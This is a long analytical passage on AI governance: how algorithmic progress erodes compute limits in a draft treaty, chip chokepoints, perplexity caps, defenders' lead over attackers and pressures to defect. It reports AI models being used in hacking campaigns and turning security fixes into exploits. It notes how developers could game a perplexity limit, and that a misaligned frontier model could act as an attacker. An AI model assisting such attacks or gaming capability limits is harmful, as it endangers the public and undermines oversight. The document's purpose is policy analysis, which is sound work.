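The best-known estimate of g comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They found that the compute language models needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, so g is roughly 3. Epoch AI, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, points out that the study covered only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and left out gains from later training.

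### What a fixed limit allows

The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues bans training runs starting at 10²⁴ operations, monitors them starting at 10²², and allows up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a run of 10²² operations would match one of today's 10²⁴ runs after ln 100 / ln 3, or about 4.2 years. One H100 would do the work of 16 today after about 2.5 years.

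The more important date is when a legal run could produce something dangerous. Matching today's runs of 10²⁴ operations would not be a disaster, since people already use such models. Scher and colleagues say nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take. If it would take 10²⁸ operations with today's methods, a run at the legal limit could produce one after 8.4 years. The margin is already shrinking, and they expect models trained at the limit to be more capable, perhaps much more, by the time an agreement takes effect.

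Cheaper chips make the limit easier to break. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year. Combined with threefold algorithmic progress, this cuts the cost of training a given model by a factor of 3.9 each year, or sixteenfold in 2.0 years and a hundredfold in 3.4. Cheaper chips let a secret developer on a fixed budget train a bigger model, while a legal developer only saves money, because a limit of 10²² operations allows the same amount of computation at any chip price.

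An H100 chip performs up to about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training. If a developer achieves 40% of that, 16 H100s would reach the monitoring threshold in 18 days, but would need about five years to reach the ban threshold. A hidden store of 1,600, worth about $50 million at 2025 prices, would reach the ban threshold in 18 days. If algorithms improved threefold each year for four years, those 1,600 chips could in 18 days match a training run four times the size of GPT-4's.

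### Newer estimates are higher and very uncertain

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study's estimate that better algorithms make training two to six times more efficient each year. Most newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses models' capability scores, training compute and release dates to estimate a yearly gain of about six times. Its estimates for three model families range from no progress to 50 times a year. An estimate based only on the models with the best algorithms of their time is about nine times a year.

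Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* offers a guess that algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of ten each year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. The published estimates it surveys range from 1.1 to 300. The author admits that the guess could change from day to day.

The highest serious estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It finds that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year for models released between 2023 and 2025, depending on how the data are averaged. Its author expected a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

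Some of the disagreement is about what to count. Ho and colleagues left out reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage, which have since become a large part of progress. MIRI includes them, and also measures how quickly anyone reproduces an existing capability, which is slightly different from what Ho and colleagues measured. Followers have an advantage in reproducing capabilities because they can train on the leaders' outputs. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute.

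Under a ban, this catch-up would eventually slow because nobody would be training stronger teacher models, but the existing ones would remain available. So the high rates are the relevant ones for estimating how soon a small run could match today's models, while lower rates are probably better for estimating how soon a legal run could surpass anything built before the ban.

The data are also poor. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and AI systems master benchmarks too quickly for anyone to track progress on them for long. Some statistical models assume that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time, which is plainly false. An Epoch AI writer reports that, according to the economist Parker Whitfill, correcting this assumption in one of the writer's own papers could reduce the estimated rate of progress by as much as a factor of nine.

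Past rates may be too low for the future if AI is speeding up the research. The estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled its pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the evaluators are confident that faster growth in compute does not explain the doubling, and that they tentatively attribute 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. If algorithmic progress really doubled its pace, g would rise from 3 to 9 and the 4.2 years would become 2.1. Researchers would still have AI's help under a treaty that let people keep using today's models.

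### Gains that appear only at large scale

These calculations assume that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate if compute stopped growing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt this.

"On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI" looked for the sources of the 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency that Ho and colleagues attributed to better algorithms between 2012 and 2023. It reversed the improvements in a small modern language model one at a time and measured how much extra compute each older version needed. Most of the improvements were worth less than a factor of two, and all of them together less than a factor of ten. Including improvements that weren't tested, the total gain at small scale was still less than a hundredfold.

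In tests at a range of sizes, the transformer's advantage over its predecessor, the LSTM, grew with scale, from 7.9 times at an easy target to 29 times at a harder one. Extrapolated to the compute of 2023, about 10²² operations, the advantage is 352 times. A better rule for dividing compute between larger models and more data added a factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the total comes from the transformer and the rule for dividing compute, both of which help more in larger runs.

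If this is right, much of the apparently steady progress in algorithms comes from a few old ideas that help more as compute increases. A compute limit would then slow algorithmic progress as well. It could also lead researchers to miss good ideas, since a method that excels in a huge run may look mediocre in a small one.

Epoch AI takes the argument seriously but notes that it extrapolates from experiments of at most 10¹⁸ operations to training runs around 100,000 times larger. The experiments also left out improvements in data. In the year before Epoch AI's survey, capabilities rose without much growth in training compute, and better data explains this rise more easily than scale does.

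Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took one published model recipe and one public data set from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models on different combinations. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes had made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became 44 times as efficient in six years, improving about 1.9-fold a year. These runs used a thousandth of the compute at which the draft treaty's monitoring would begin, so a good deal of progress would continue well below that threshold.

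In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) suspects that dependence on scale makes only a small difference to the rates of algorithmic progress companies measure from year to year. In one invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 methods would need 10²⁶ operations to match the second model, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. If the company had used the new methods with only 10²⁵ operations, the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result, a gain of 2.5 times. At these yearly rates, holding compute constant would lengthen the time to a hundredfold gain from 3.8 years to 5.0.

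The draft treaty would force developers back to a smaller scale, because its ban starts at a twentieth of the compute GPT-4 used. Some recent methods work less well at that scale, so developers would lose some efficiency once and then start gaining again.

### Would past discoveries have survived a limit?

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides innovations into two kinds. Compute-independent innovations, such as a better way of telling a model where each word is in a sentence, help about equally at every scale. Compute-dependent innovations help little or even do harm in small models but help a lot in large ones. Examples are the transformer, which the paper estimates was worth a factor of 20 to 50, and "mixture of experts" designs, which use only part of the model for each word and are worth a factor of about 7.

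Sanderson and colleagues tested several compute-independent and compute-dependent innovations in nanoGPT, a small open-source language model, at two sizes. The compute-independent innovations together gave a gain of up to 3.5 times, equal to 14 months of progress at a rate of threefold a year. The compute-dependent ones made the smaller model worse and had roughly no net effect on the larger one. They conclude that limits on hardware would slow progress but not stop it.

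A limit on computing power does more to stop people from using a large-scale innovation than from finding it. By Sanderson and colleagues' figures, the base version of the original transformer took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations to train in 2017, while the best rival at translating English into French took 7.7 × 10¹⁹. Under the draft treaty, the transformer's inventors could have used 3,000 times as much compute without telling anybody. Barnett (2025), in *Compute requirements for algorithmic innovation in frontier AI models*, looked at 36 innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible even under a cap of 8 H100s, or a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model.

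The table shows how many years a compute limit would take to weaken by various amounts at each rate. The fifth column also includes the effect of chips improving by a factor of 1.3 each year in computing power per dollar.

| Gain per year | Estimate from | 16-fold gain | 100-fold gain | 100-fold fall in cost | 10,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times | Patel and Han, small runs only | 4.4 | 7.3 | 5.1 | 14.6 |
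| 2.1 times | Gundlach and colleagues | 3.7 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 12.4 |
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues | 2.5 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 8.4 |
| 6 times | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 1.5 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| 10 times | Epoch AI | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| 20 times | MIRI, catching up only | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 3.1 |

The last column shows how many years it would take before a legal run of 10²⁴ operations could match a run of 10²⁸ today. The bottom figure is probably too low, because nobody has built such a model yet for others to copy. But even at the slowest rate, this would take less than the 15 years that the treaty example allowed for reaching a secure state. So unless dangerous AI needs much more than 10²⁸ operations, a fixed limit would probably not last long enough by itself.

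### More developers and no early warning

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more people can afford a given capability. For example, training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model.

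Without a limit on computing power, the biggest spenders benefit from the performance effect and stay ahead, so they are likely to encounter dangerous capabilities first. Pilz and colleagues see this as an opportunity because governments can watch a few large companies and prepare defences before everyone else catches up.

But a compute limit stops the richest legal developer at the same 10²⁴ operations as everyone else, while the access effect keeps bringing poorer developers up to that limit. Many of them might then reach a dangerous capability at about the same time, with no leader to discover it first and warn the others. Models trained before the ban would provide some warning until legal models overtook them. After that, a government might want to let one closely guarded project go slightly over the limit to see what was coming, but that project would be building what the treaty is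 meant to prevent.

### How long can the chip chokepoint last?

A supply chokepoint weakens as the countries it excludes learn to do more with the chips they have. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had slowed to comply with American export rules. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million hours on full H100s and performed no better. Sanderson and colleagues treat this elevenfold difference with caution, because the two models differ in other ways and some people doubt DeepSeek's numbers. The controls did hurt DeepSeek, whose chief executive they quote as saying that money had never been the problem and "bans on shipments of advanced chips" were.

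A tenfold disadvantage in chips sets an excluded country back about two years if algorithms improve threefold a year, or one year if they improve tenfold, provided the country learns the same methods. The delay could be longer if Gundlach and colleagues are right that the largest developers gain most from new algorithms.

The H800 also shows how the rules change. The United States restricted sales of the best AI chips to China in October 2022, and Nvidia designed the H800 to stay within the new limits. A year later the government banned H800 sales to China too, but Chinese companies kept the chips they had already bought, and DeepSeek trained V3 on them in 2024. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, an improved H100.

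Smuggling weakens the controls further. The same month, the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At roughly $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, enough to perform 10²⁴ operations in six days. A few thousand smuggled chips matter little in a race between countries that own millions, but they could be enough to break a strict worldwide limit.

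Making the chips in China is harder without EUV machines. By 2023 SMIC, mainland China's largest chipmaker, was producing fairly advanced chips for Huawei with older lithography machines by printing the finest layers in several passes. This takes longer and wastes more chips, so it is a poor way to make millions of them, though it may be good enough for a government that cares little about cost.

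It is hard to estimate how many years this limit will last. EUV took decades to develop, so the equipment monopoly could plausibly last another ten years. Political support for using it looks much less durable, because the US government changed which chips China could buy at least three times between 2022 and 2025. A worldwide halt would also need governments to restrict their own countries' access to the equipment, which current export controls don't require.

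The growing stock of chips also limits how long inspections can be delayed. If the world's stock of AI computing power doubles every nine months, in line with recent chip sales, inspectors who start three years from now will have 16 times as much to find as there is today. Closing every chip factory would not affect the chips already in use.

### Lowering the limit

The obvious remedy is to lower the thresholds as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues allow for this and would leave such changes to a small council led by the United States and China, so that the treaty can adapt quickly.

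If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the ban's threshold would have to fall from 10²⁴ operations to about 4 × 10²¹ after five years, which is below today's monitoring threshold. After ten years it would be 1.7 × 10¹⁹, less than the larger version of the original 2017 transformer used. The 16-chip allowance would shrink to a fifteenth of one H100 after five years, less than a good gaming graphics card provides. By then, inspectors would have to worry about students and hobbyists, and many harmless scientific models would be illegal to train.

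Nobody would know exactly how fast to lower the limit, either. If the council assumed threefold progress a year and the true rate was sixfold, the limit would be 32 times too high after five years. If the council overestimated progress, it would ban a lot of harmless work, and members would have good reason to complain.

Another option is to start with a very strict limit and keep it fixed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* makes a similar point about inspection, that the amount of monitored compute has to start large or grow over time.

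### Restricting research

Slowing the research itself would make every other limit last longer. If restrictions cut the yearly gain from threefold to 1.7-fold, a hundredfold gain would take about 8.7 years instead of 4.2.

Scher and colleagues would ban research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to verify. For instance, a training method that worked well on scattered home computers would make the inspectors' lists of large chip stores much less useful. Interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers would help enforce the rules.

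Restrictions on algorithmic research are probably the hardest part of the treaty to enforce. Chips are easier to monitor because they come from a few large factories and use a lot of electricity, while a new algorithm can fit in an email. Half of the innovations Barnett studied needed so little hardware that a research group could have worked on them unnoticed. Patel and Han also found that much of the progress came from collecting and cleaning data, which is difficult to police because companies do it for many ordinary reasons.

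If many of the biggest gains appear only at large scale, though, enforcement becomes easier. Secret researchers might be unable to tell which of their promising ideas worked without a large test that inspectors could detect. They might also be content to wait, since a government planning to leave the treaty would want to stockpile as many unused ideas as possible.

### Limiting what models can do

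Algorithmic progress would not weaken a limit on measured capability, since a better algorithm would only bring developers to the limit with less compute. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would pass each limit only after showing they had adequate safeguards.

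The measure they suggested is perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist had put forward eight days earlier in an essay, *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. Perplexity is

exp(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A model that always gave the right answer a one-in-four chance would have a perplexity of 4, and a better model would have a lower one. The logarithm of perplexity is called the loss.

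OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, also published the company's results. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the new pace, a year's progress at the old rate takes about seven weeks, so a committee that reviewed the limit on computing power yearly would be much too slow.

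The main weakness of a perplexity limit is that perplexity measures only pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit at GPT-4's level would have allowed nearly all the progress of those years, including models that reason step by step.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 open-weight models and found that, at a fixed perplexity, scores on a general capability index still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of AI progress. Ivanov is unsure that it is, especially because companies would put more effort into later training once a limit stopped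 them from lowering perplexity further.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes that last point too in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. On 4 December, he published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. But he argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, that developers could easily manipulate it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

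A company could manipulate its model's perplexity very simply. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a brilliant model that never writes the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite and it passes any limit on how low perplexity can go. Auditors would catch that trick, but they would need access to the training code and data to catch subtler ones. Sometimes it might be unclear whether a company was cheating or had just changed its methods.

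Larsen and colleagues also worry about overhang: companies would keep discovering better pretraining methods that they couldn't use, and anyone who got past the limit, by breaking it or by theft, could catch up very quickly. OpenAI's graph may contain an example. In *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that the sudden improvement of 2026 came from two years of accumulated research and spare compute, which OpenAI could use only after it had fixed its problems with larger training runs. gw doesn't claim to be certain, but if this explanation is right, a seven-fold acceleration followed an accidental pause of just two years.

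Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal. An overhang does harm only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained, and they think companies could start with a flawed standard and improve it. They would much prefer a version that also limited research into pretraining methods, but that would again require policing ideas, which is difficult.

A capability limit also works only if inspectors can test the model. That could work for companies that have agreed to testing, but inspectors can't measure the perplexity of a model they don't know exists. They would therefore still need to find and count chips, and a treaty would need both a compute limit low enough to catch hidden projects and a capability limit for known ones.

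## How long can defenders stay ahead of attackers?

Defenders can gain a lead because careful developers usually get a new capability before criminals or terrorists do, which gives other people time to prepare. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call this interval the critical period. Other writers call it an adaptation buffer.

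A careful developer's lead over attackers protects people only while deployment time is shorter than diffusion time. Both start on the day the first careful developer has a capability. Diffusion time ends when attackers can get the capability, and deployment time ends when people have built defences against it and put them into use.

Suppose a capability takes 7 months to spread and 18 months to defend against. People are exposed to it for the 11 months in between. If another dangerous capability appears at least every 11 months, people are always exposed to at least one, even though defenders eventually deal with each.

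Defenders have to be ready in time for every new dangerous capability. If one appears each year and defenders have a 90% chance of being ready for it, the chance that they are never late in 15 years is 0.9¹⁵, or 21%. With a 99% chance each year, it is 86%. The 90% figure amounts to a hazard of about 10.5% a year, compared with 6.5% for the treaty in the earlier example, though being late doesn't always lead to catastrophe.

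### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

One way to estimate diffusion time is to compare the best closed models, which run only on servers their developers control, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The developer of an open-weight model can't take it back or watch how people use it, and users can train away its safeguards.

According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight models were about three months behind the leading closed models in October 2025 and four months behind in May 2026. In hacking ability, they were six to seven months behind in October 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. The longer lag is probably more realistic, because developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not.

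The gap between open and closed models narrowed sharply before 2025. SemiAnalysis estimates that open models caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, 16 months after its release, but matched GPT-4o in about seven months. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. It may have widened a little since then, but the average gap on Epoch AI's general index only went from 7 to 8 points, which is too small a change to call a trend.

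A lag of a few months can hide a large difference in ability. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier in June 2026. By then, the best closed model was nine points ahead on the same index. Defenders had those 3.4 months to prepare for what GLM-5.2 can do. The nine-point gap matters if they can use the stronger model for defense.

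National leads are similar in size. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, half the time Gan allows a rival. Such a pause would also use up the defensive lead, because Chinese models would keep improving while American ones did not.

Attackers don't always have to wait for an open model. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes a hacker who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to help run a large campaign of break-ins. Once a company sells access to its best model, attackers may be able to use it almost immediately, depending on how well the company keeps them out. But companies have a new model for a while before they release it, and they could let defenders use it first.

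The largest open-weight models also need expensive hardware. Kimi-K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). It has 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, so hardly anybody could run it at home. But Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the leading models within a year, so the need for large servers delays attackers by months.

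None of these intervals helps against a misaligned frontier model. If the most capable AI is the attacker, it has its abilities from the day its training ends, and defenders have only weaker models to use against it. A defensive lead mainly protects against misuse, and preventing loss of control would still require alignment or oversight.

### Software: the PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that powers about 70% of websites. In 2024, researchers found several worrying bugs in it, which went unfixed because nobody could exploit them. Earlier in 2026, a team at the security firm Calif used AI to help turn two of them into working attacks (Whittaker 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security*). The team told the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, and months of confidential work followed to get fixes to the largest hosting companies before the public release on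 21 October.

Attackers had started by then. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October. The attackers may have stolen the details or found the flaws independently. A security executive quoted in *Millions of hacking attempts as companies, governments rush to patch PHP flaws* (2026) said details became public before the fixes were ready, but Whittaker thinks the secrecy largely held. Banks, airlines, railways and tax offices from Tokyo to Helsinki shut down services as a precaution.

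By 22 October, the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts to exploit PHP2Shell, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had worked yet (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). By 26 October, one researcher had recorded 35 successful attacks on decoy servers, set up in a way that made the attack easier. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported no widespread exploitation at that point.

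Evidence of real break-ins emerged over the next few days. Greig's *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (2026) reported on 29 October that the security firm GreyNoise had seen at least six successful attacks. Another firm, Dream, described a suspected Chinese campaign against servers affiliated with the US government. The attackers used the PHP flaws to run commands on a firewall, then used a separate Linux flaw to take full control. They took control of 25 servers with help from AI, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026).

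These attacks were targeted, and the mass break-ins many people feared had still not appeared in those reports. On 3 December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted.

Attacks began before most servers had the fix, so by the simple test, the defenders lost. Deployment is also far from finished. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* notes that versions 8.1 and older get no official fix, so their users have to upgrade or find another protection. The damage was limited partly because large hosts got the fixes early and website owners could switch their sites off. Whittaker also credits luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit.

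That luck may not last, because the security firm Trail of Bits says it has built a reliable attack that works on ordinary PHP servers, though it hasn't published it. React2Shell, a flaw in a popular web framework, is easier to exploit. In the campaign that The DFIR Report uncovered, the hacker scanned millions of targets for it and broke into more than 900.

A security fix can help attackers because it shows them where the flaw is. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. Developers who publish a fix in open code may therefore have only days to get it to all users.

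AI can also speed up writing fixes, but somebody has to check and install them. Whittaker says the PHP Foundation is receiving more bug reports while its number of contributors stays about the same. More money for such projects would shorten deployment time without any new technology.

### Biology: why defence takes longer

Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within two days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020. Britain and the United States authorised their first Covid vaccines that December, after trials. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Design was already the quickest step, so using AI to speed it up would save little time. Researchers running trials still have to wait to see who falls ill, factories need time to make billions of doses, and health workers have to reach people in person.

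A lead in AI may also be less useful for making vaccines than for fixing software. Software defenders can search their own code for flaws before attackers do, but vaccine makers can't know which of the many possible pathogens an attacker will choose. Work on a matching vaccine may therefore not begin until people are ill. Searching in advance for the deadliest designs would create recipes that somebody could steal.

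Attackers face delays too, because they need a laboratory, materials and practical skill, none of which come with a downloaded model. But Heim and Pilz note that specialised models for predicting how viruses interact with their hosts may not need much computing power. A small group could then get a dangerous capability before any large company did, and there would be no critical period.

A finished defence would have to work against pathogens nobody had seen. If each infected person would infect R others without protection, an outbreak shrinks when protection blocks more than 1 − 1/R of transmission. The threshold is 67% for an R of 3 and 83% for an R of 6. Suppose air filters and germicidal lamps in shared buildings halved transmission, and good reusable masks cut what remained by 70%. Together they would block 85%, enough to shrink either outbreak.

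People would wear the masks only during an emergency, so they would also need early warning, for instance from laboratories that routinely check sewage for unfamiliar genetic material. Equipping most of the world's shared buildings could take decades. Even then, these measures would do little against a pathogen that spread through insects or attacked crops. But governments could start now, without waiting to see what the next AI model can do.

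### Does defence win in the long run?

The number of flaws in software depends on how fast new code adds them as well as how fast defenders remove them. Optimists argue that a program has only so many flaws, and that AI will help defenders find and fix them until few remain. If a is the number of serious flaws that new code adds each month, and b is the share of existing flaws that defenders remove each month, the number of flaws settles at a / b. With 10 new flaws a month and a 5% removal rate, that is 200. If AI raised the removal rate to 20%, the number would fall to 50. But if AI also led people to write four times as much code, with as many flaws per line, it would return to 200.

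Whether a bug counts as a flaw also depends on who is attacking. The PHP bugs seemed harmless in 2024 and became dangerous when researchers had better tools. A month after the fixes came out, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported another flaw that reopened the same route. Fixing old code still permanently removes many opportunities for attack, but defenders may have to search the same program again whenever AI improves.

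Another hopeful argument is that the leading developers will keep advancing as others catch up. Heim and Pilz suggest that large developers could use their more advanced models to build defensive tools and run more copies of them than attackers can afford. Society could also use each critical period to adapt, provided developers warned governments early about what their models could do.

A relative advantage is not always enough, though. Once an attacker's model is good enough to help make a deadly pathogen, a better model in a defender's hands doesn't make the pathogen less deadly. Heim and Pilz accept that biotechnology may greatly favour attack, even when defenders have superior models. For such capabilities, they want governments to be ready to restrict access to computing power early. The defensive lead would then depend on another defeater.

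Much of this disagreement comes from thinking about different fields. Optimists have a good case in software, where people can usually recover and learn when a defence comes too late. Barnett and Scher's pessimism is more persuasive in biology, because one successful attack could kill millions before anyone improved the defences.

### Which defences last?

Some defences are lasting stocks, which keep working once built, such as clean-air systems in buildings and supplies of reusable masks. In software, developers can rewrite old programs in languages that rule out whole classes of error, or prove mathematically that a critical program has no flaw of a given kind. If such a defence already covers the next capability, its deployment time is zero. Stocks still need upkeep because filters clog and masks age, and a proof covers only the properties that somebody thought to state.

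Other defences need renewing as models and threats change. Developers have to train each new model to refuse dangerous requests, test whether users can get round that training, and update their misuse filters. Security companies must keep adjusting their detection tools as attackers change their methods, and a vaccine made for one pathogen may be useless against another.

Once every supplier of synthetic DNA checks its customers, the habit and the legal duty to do so can last for decades. But the software that screens orders would have to improve as quickly as the design tools, because a list of known dangerous sequences would miss a new one that an AI had designed to do the same harm.

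## Why does the temptation to break an agreement grow while it lasts?

A country that stops developing AI gives up any income that stronger AI would have brought, and this opportunity cost compounds over a long halt. If stronger AI would raise the country's growth from 2% to 5% a year, the income it gives up equals about 3% of what it actually earns in the first year of the halt, 34% in the tenth and 79% in the twentieth.

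A government is tempted by how much it could gain from leaving now, since leaving can't recover the income it has already lost. Like the lost income, that potential gain grows over time, because chips get cheaper, researchers find better methods and businesses find more uses for AI. A country that leaves in year ten can therefore build a more powerful system, and build it faster, than one that leaves in year one. The potential military gain grows in the same way.

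Meanwhile, the danger may come to feel remote, because nobody sees a dangerous system misbehave if nobody builds one. A decade without incidents is almost no evidence that the halt was unnecessary, since the systems it was meant to prevent don't exist. But officials who took office after the original scare may conclude that it was a false alarm.

### Rivals, companies, voters and patients

Differences in growth between rival states create pressure to break an agreement. Cappelen and colleagues imagine labour unrest leading Europe to ban AI development while the United States and China carry on. Countries without a ban would grow faster, giving the others a powerful reason to abandon theirs. Even small differences matter if they last, and AI could make them large. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an American economy growing by 150% a year and a Chinese one growing by 100%. After ten years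 the American economy would have grown nine times as much, and the United States could easily crush China. Plan A would therefore confine AI-assisted growth to special zones that all parties monitor.

Companies answer to investors. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and has put its potential market at $30 trillion. According to Tangermann (2026), in *Bloomberg Finds That the AI Industry's Finances Are a "Wobbly House of Cards"*, investors began to worry about the industry's finances once most of the leading AI companies wanted to slow down.

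A company loses less under a rule that binds everyone than by stopping alone, because its competitors can't take its customers. That may be why the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably when Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed slowing down together. But Karpf points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race, and a company that has fallen behind has less reason to accept a rule that keeps it behind.

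Voters in the United States are now pushing towards restraint. Leading the Future, a political fund that set out with more than $100 million to discourage AI regulation, reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, while funds that favour AI safety became a major force (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Support for restraint could weaken during a halt, because voters would notice slow wage growth but not the catastrophe they had avoided.

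Some unpopular technologies do stay banned. Cappelen and colleagues mention that New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol, under a law inspired by worries about automation. But drivers lose very little from the ban, and the loss doesn't grow. A ban on advanced AI would be much harder to keep for as long.

A delay of a few years can decide whether a patient lives. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recalls starting out as a biologist looking for better treatments. He still wants the extra year or two for safety work, and thinks progress would seem fast even with that delay. A two-year delay is easier to defend to a patient than a thirty-year one. Any delay would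 get harder to defend if existing AI brought researchers close to a cure and they said that one more generation of models would get them there.

### How much time would a country have to respond?

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows how an agreement can become harder to keep even if both sides obey it and neither changes its aims. It models two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. Both pause when the leader's AI can automate machine-learning engineering, but they continue safety research. The argument has five steps.

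1. **Catch-up time.** The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. At first, learning from the leader supplies 81% of its progress. If the leader halts, there is less and less left to learn as the gap closes, so the follower slows down and needs 12 months to close a six-month gap. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the catch-up time is ln(1 + u) / δ. Here δ is the share of the gap that learning closes each month, and u is the ratio of learning to own research when the leader halts.
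2. **Response window.** Now suppose both countries have halted and the follower secretly starts again. The leader has to notice and restart before the follower catches up. The response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart, which is zero in the main example. Computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a follower that cheats later can do more research each month. Its catch-up time falls to 8.61 months after a year and 5.74 after two, although the gap in capability hasn't changed.
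3. **Temptation.** Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances without an answer gets 3.2, and one that waits while the other advances gets 0.6. If the leader catches the follower in time, it restarts, and both get the payoff of a race.
4. **Deterrence.** Let m be the rate at which monitoring exposes a secret programme, in findings per month. The chance of exposing it within a window of w months is 1 − exp(−mw). Cheating doesn't pay as long as exp(−mw) × (3.2 − 1.0) is no more than 2.5 − 1.0. This requires m to be at least ln(2.2 / 1.5) / w, or 0.383 / w, so halving the window doubles the monitoring needed.
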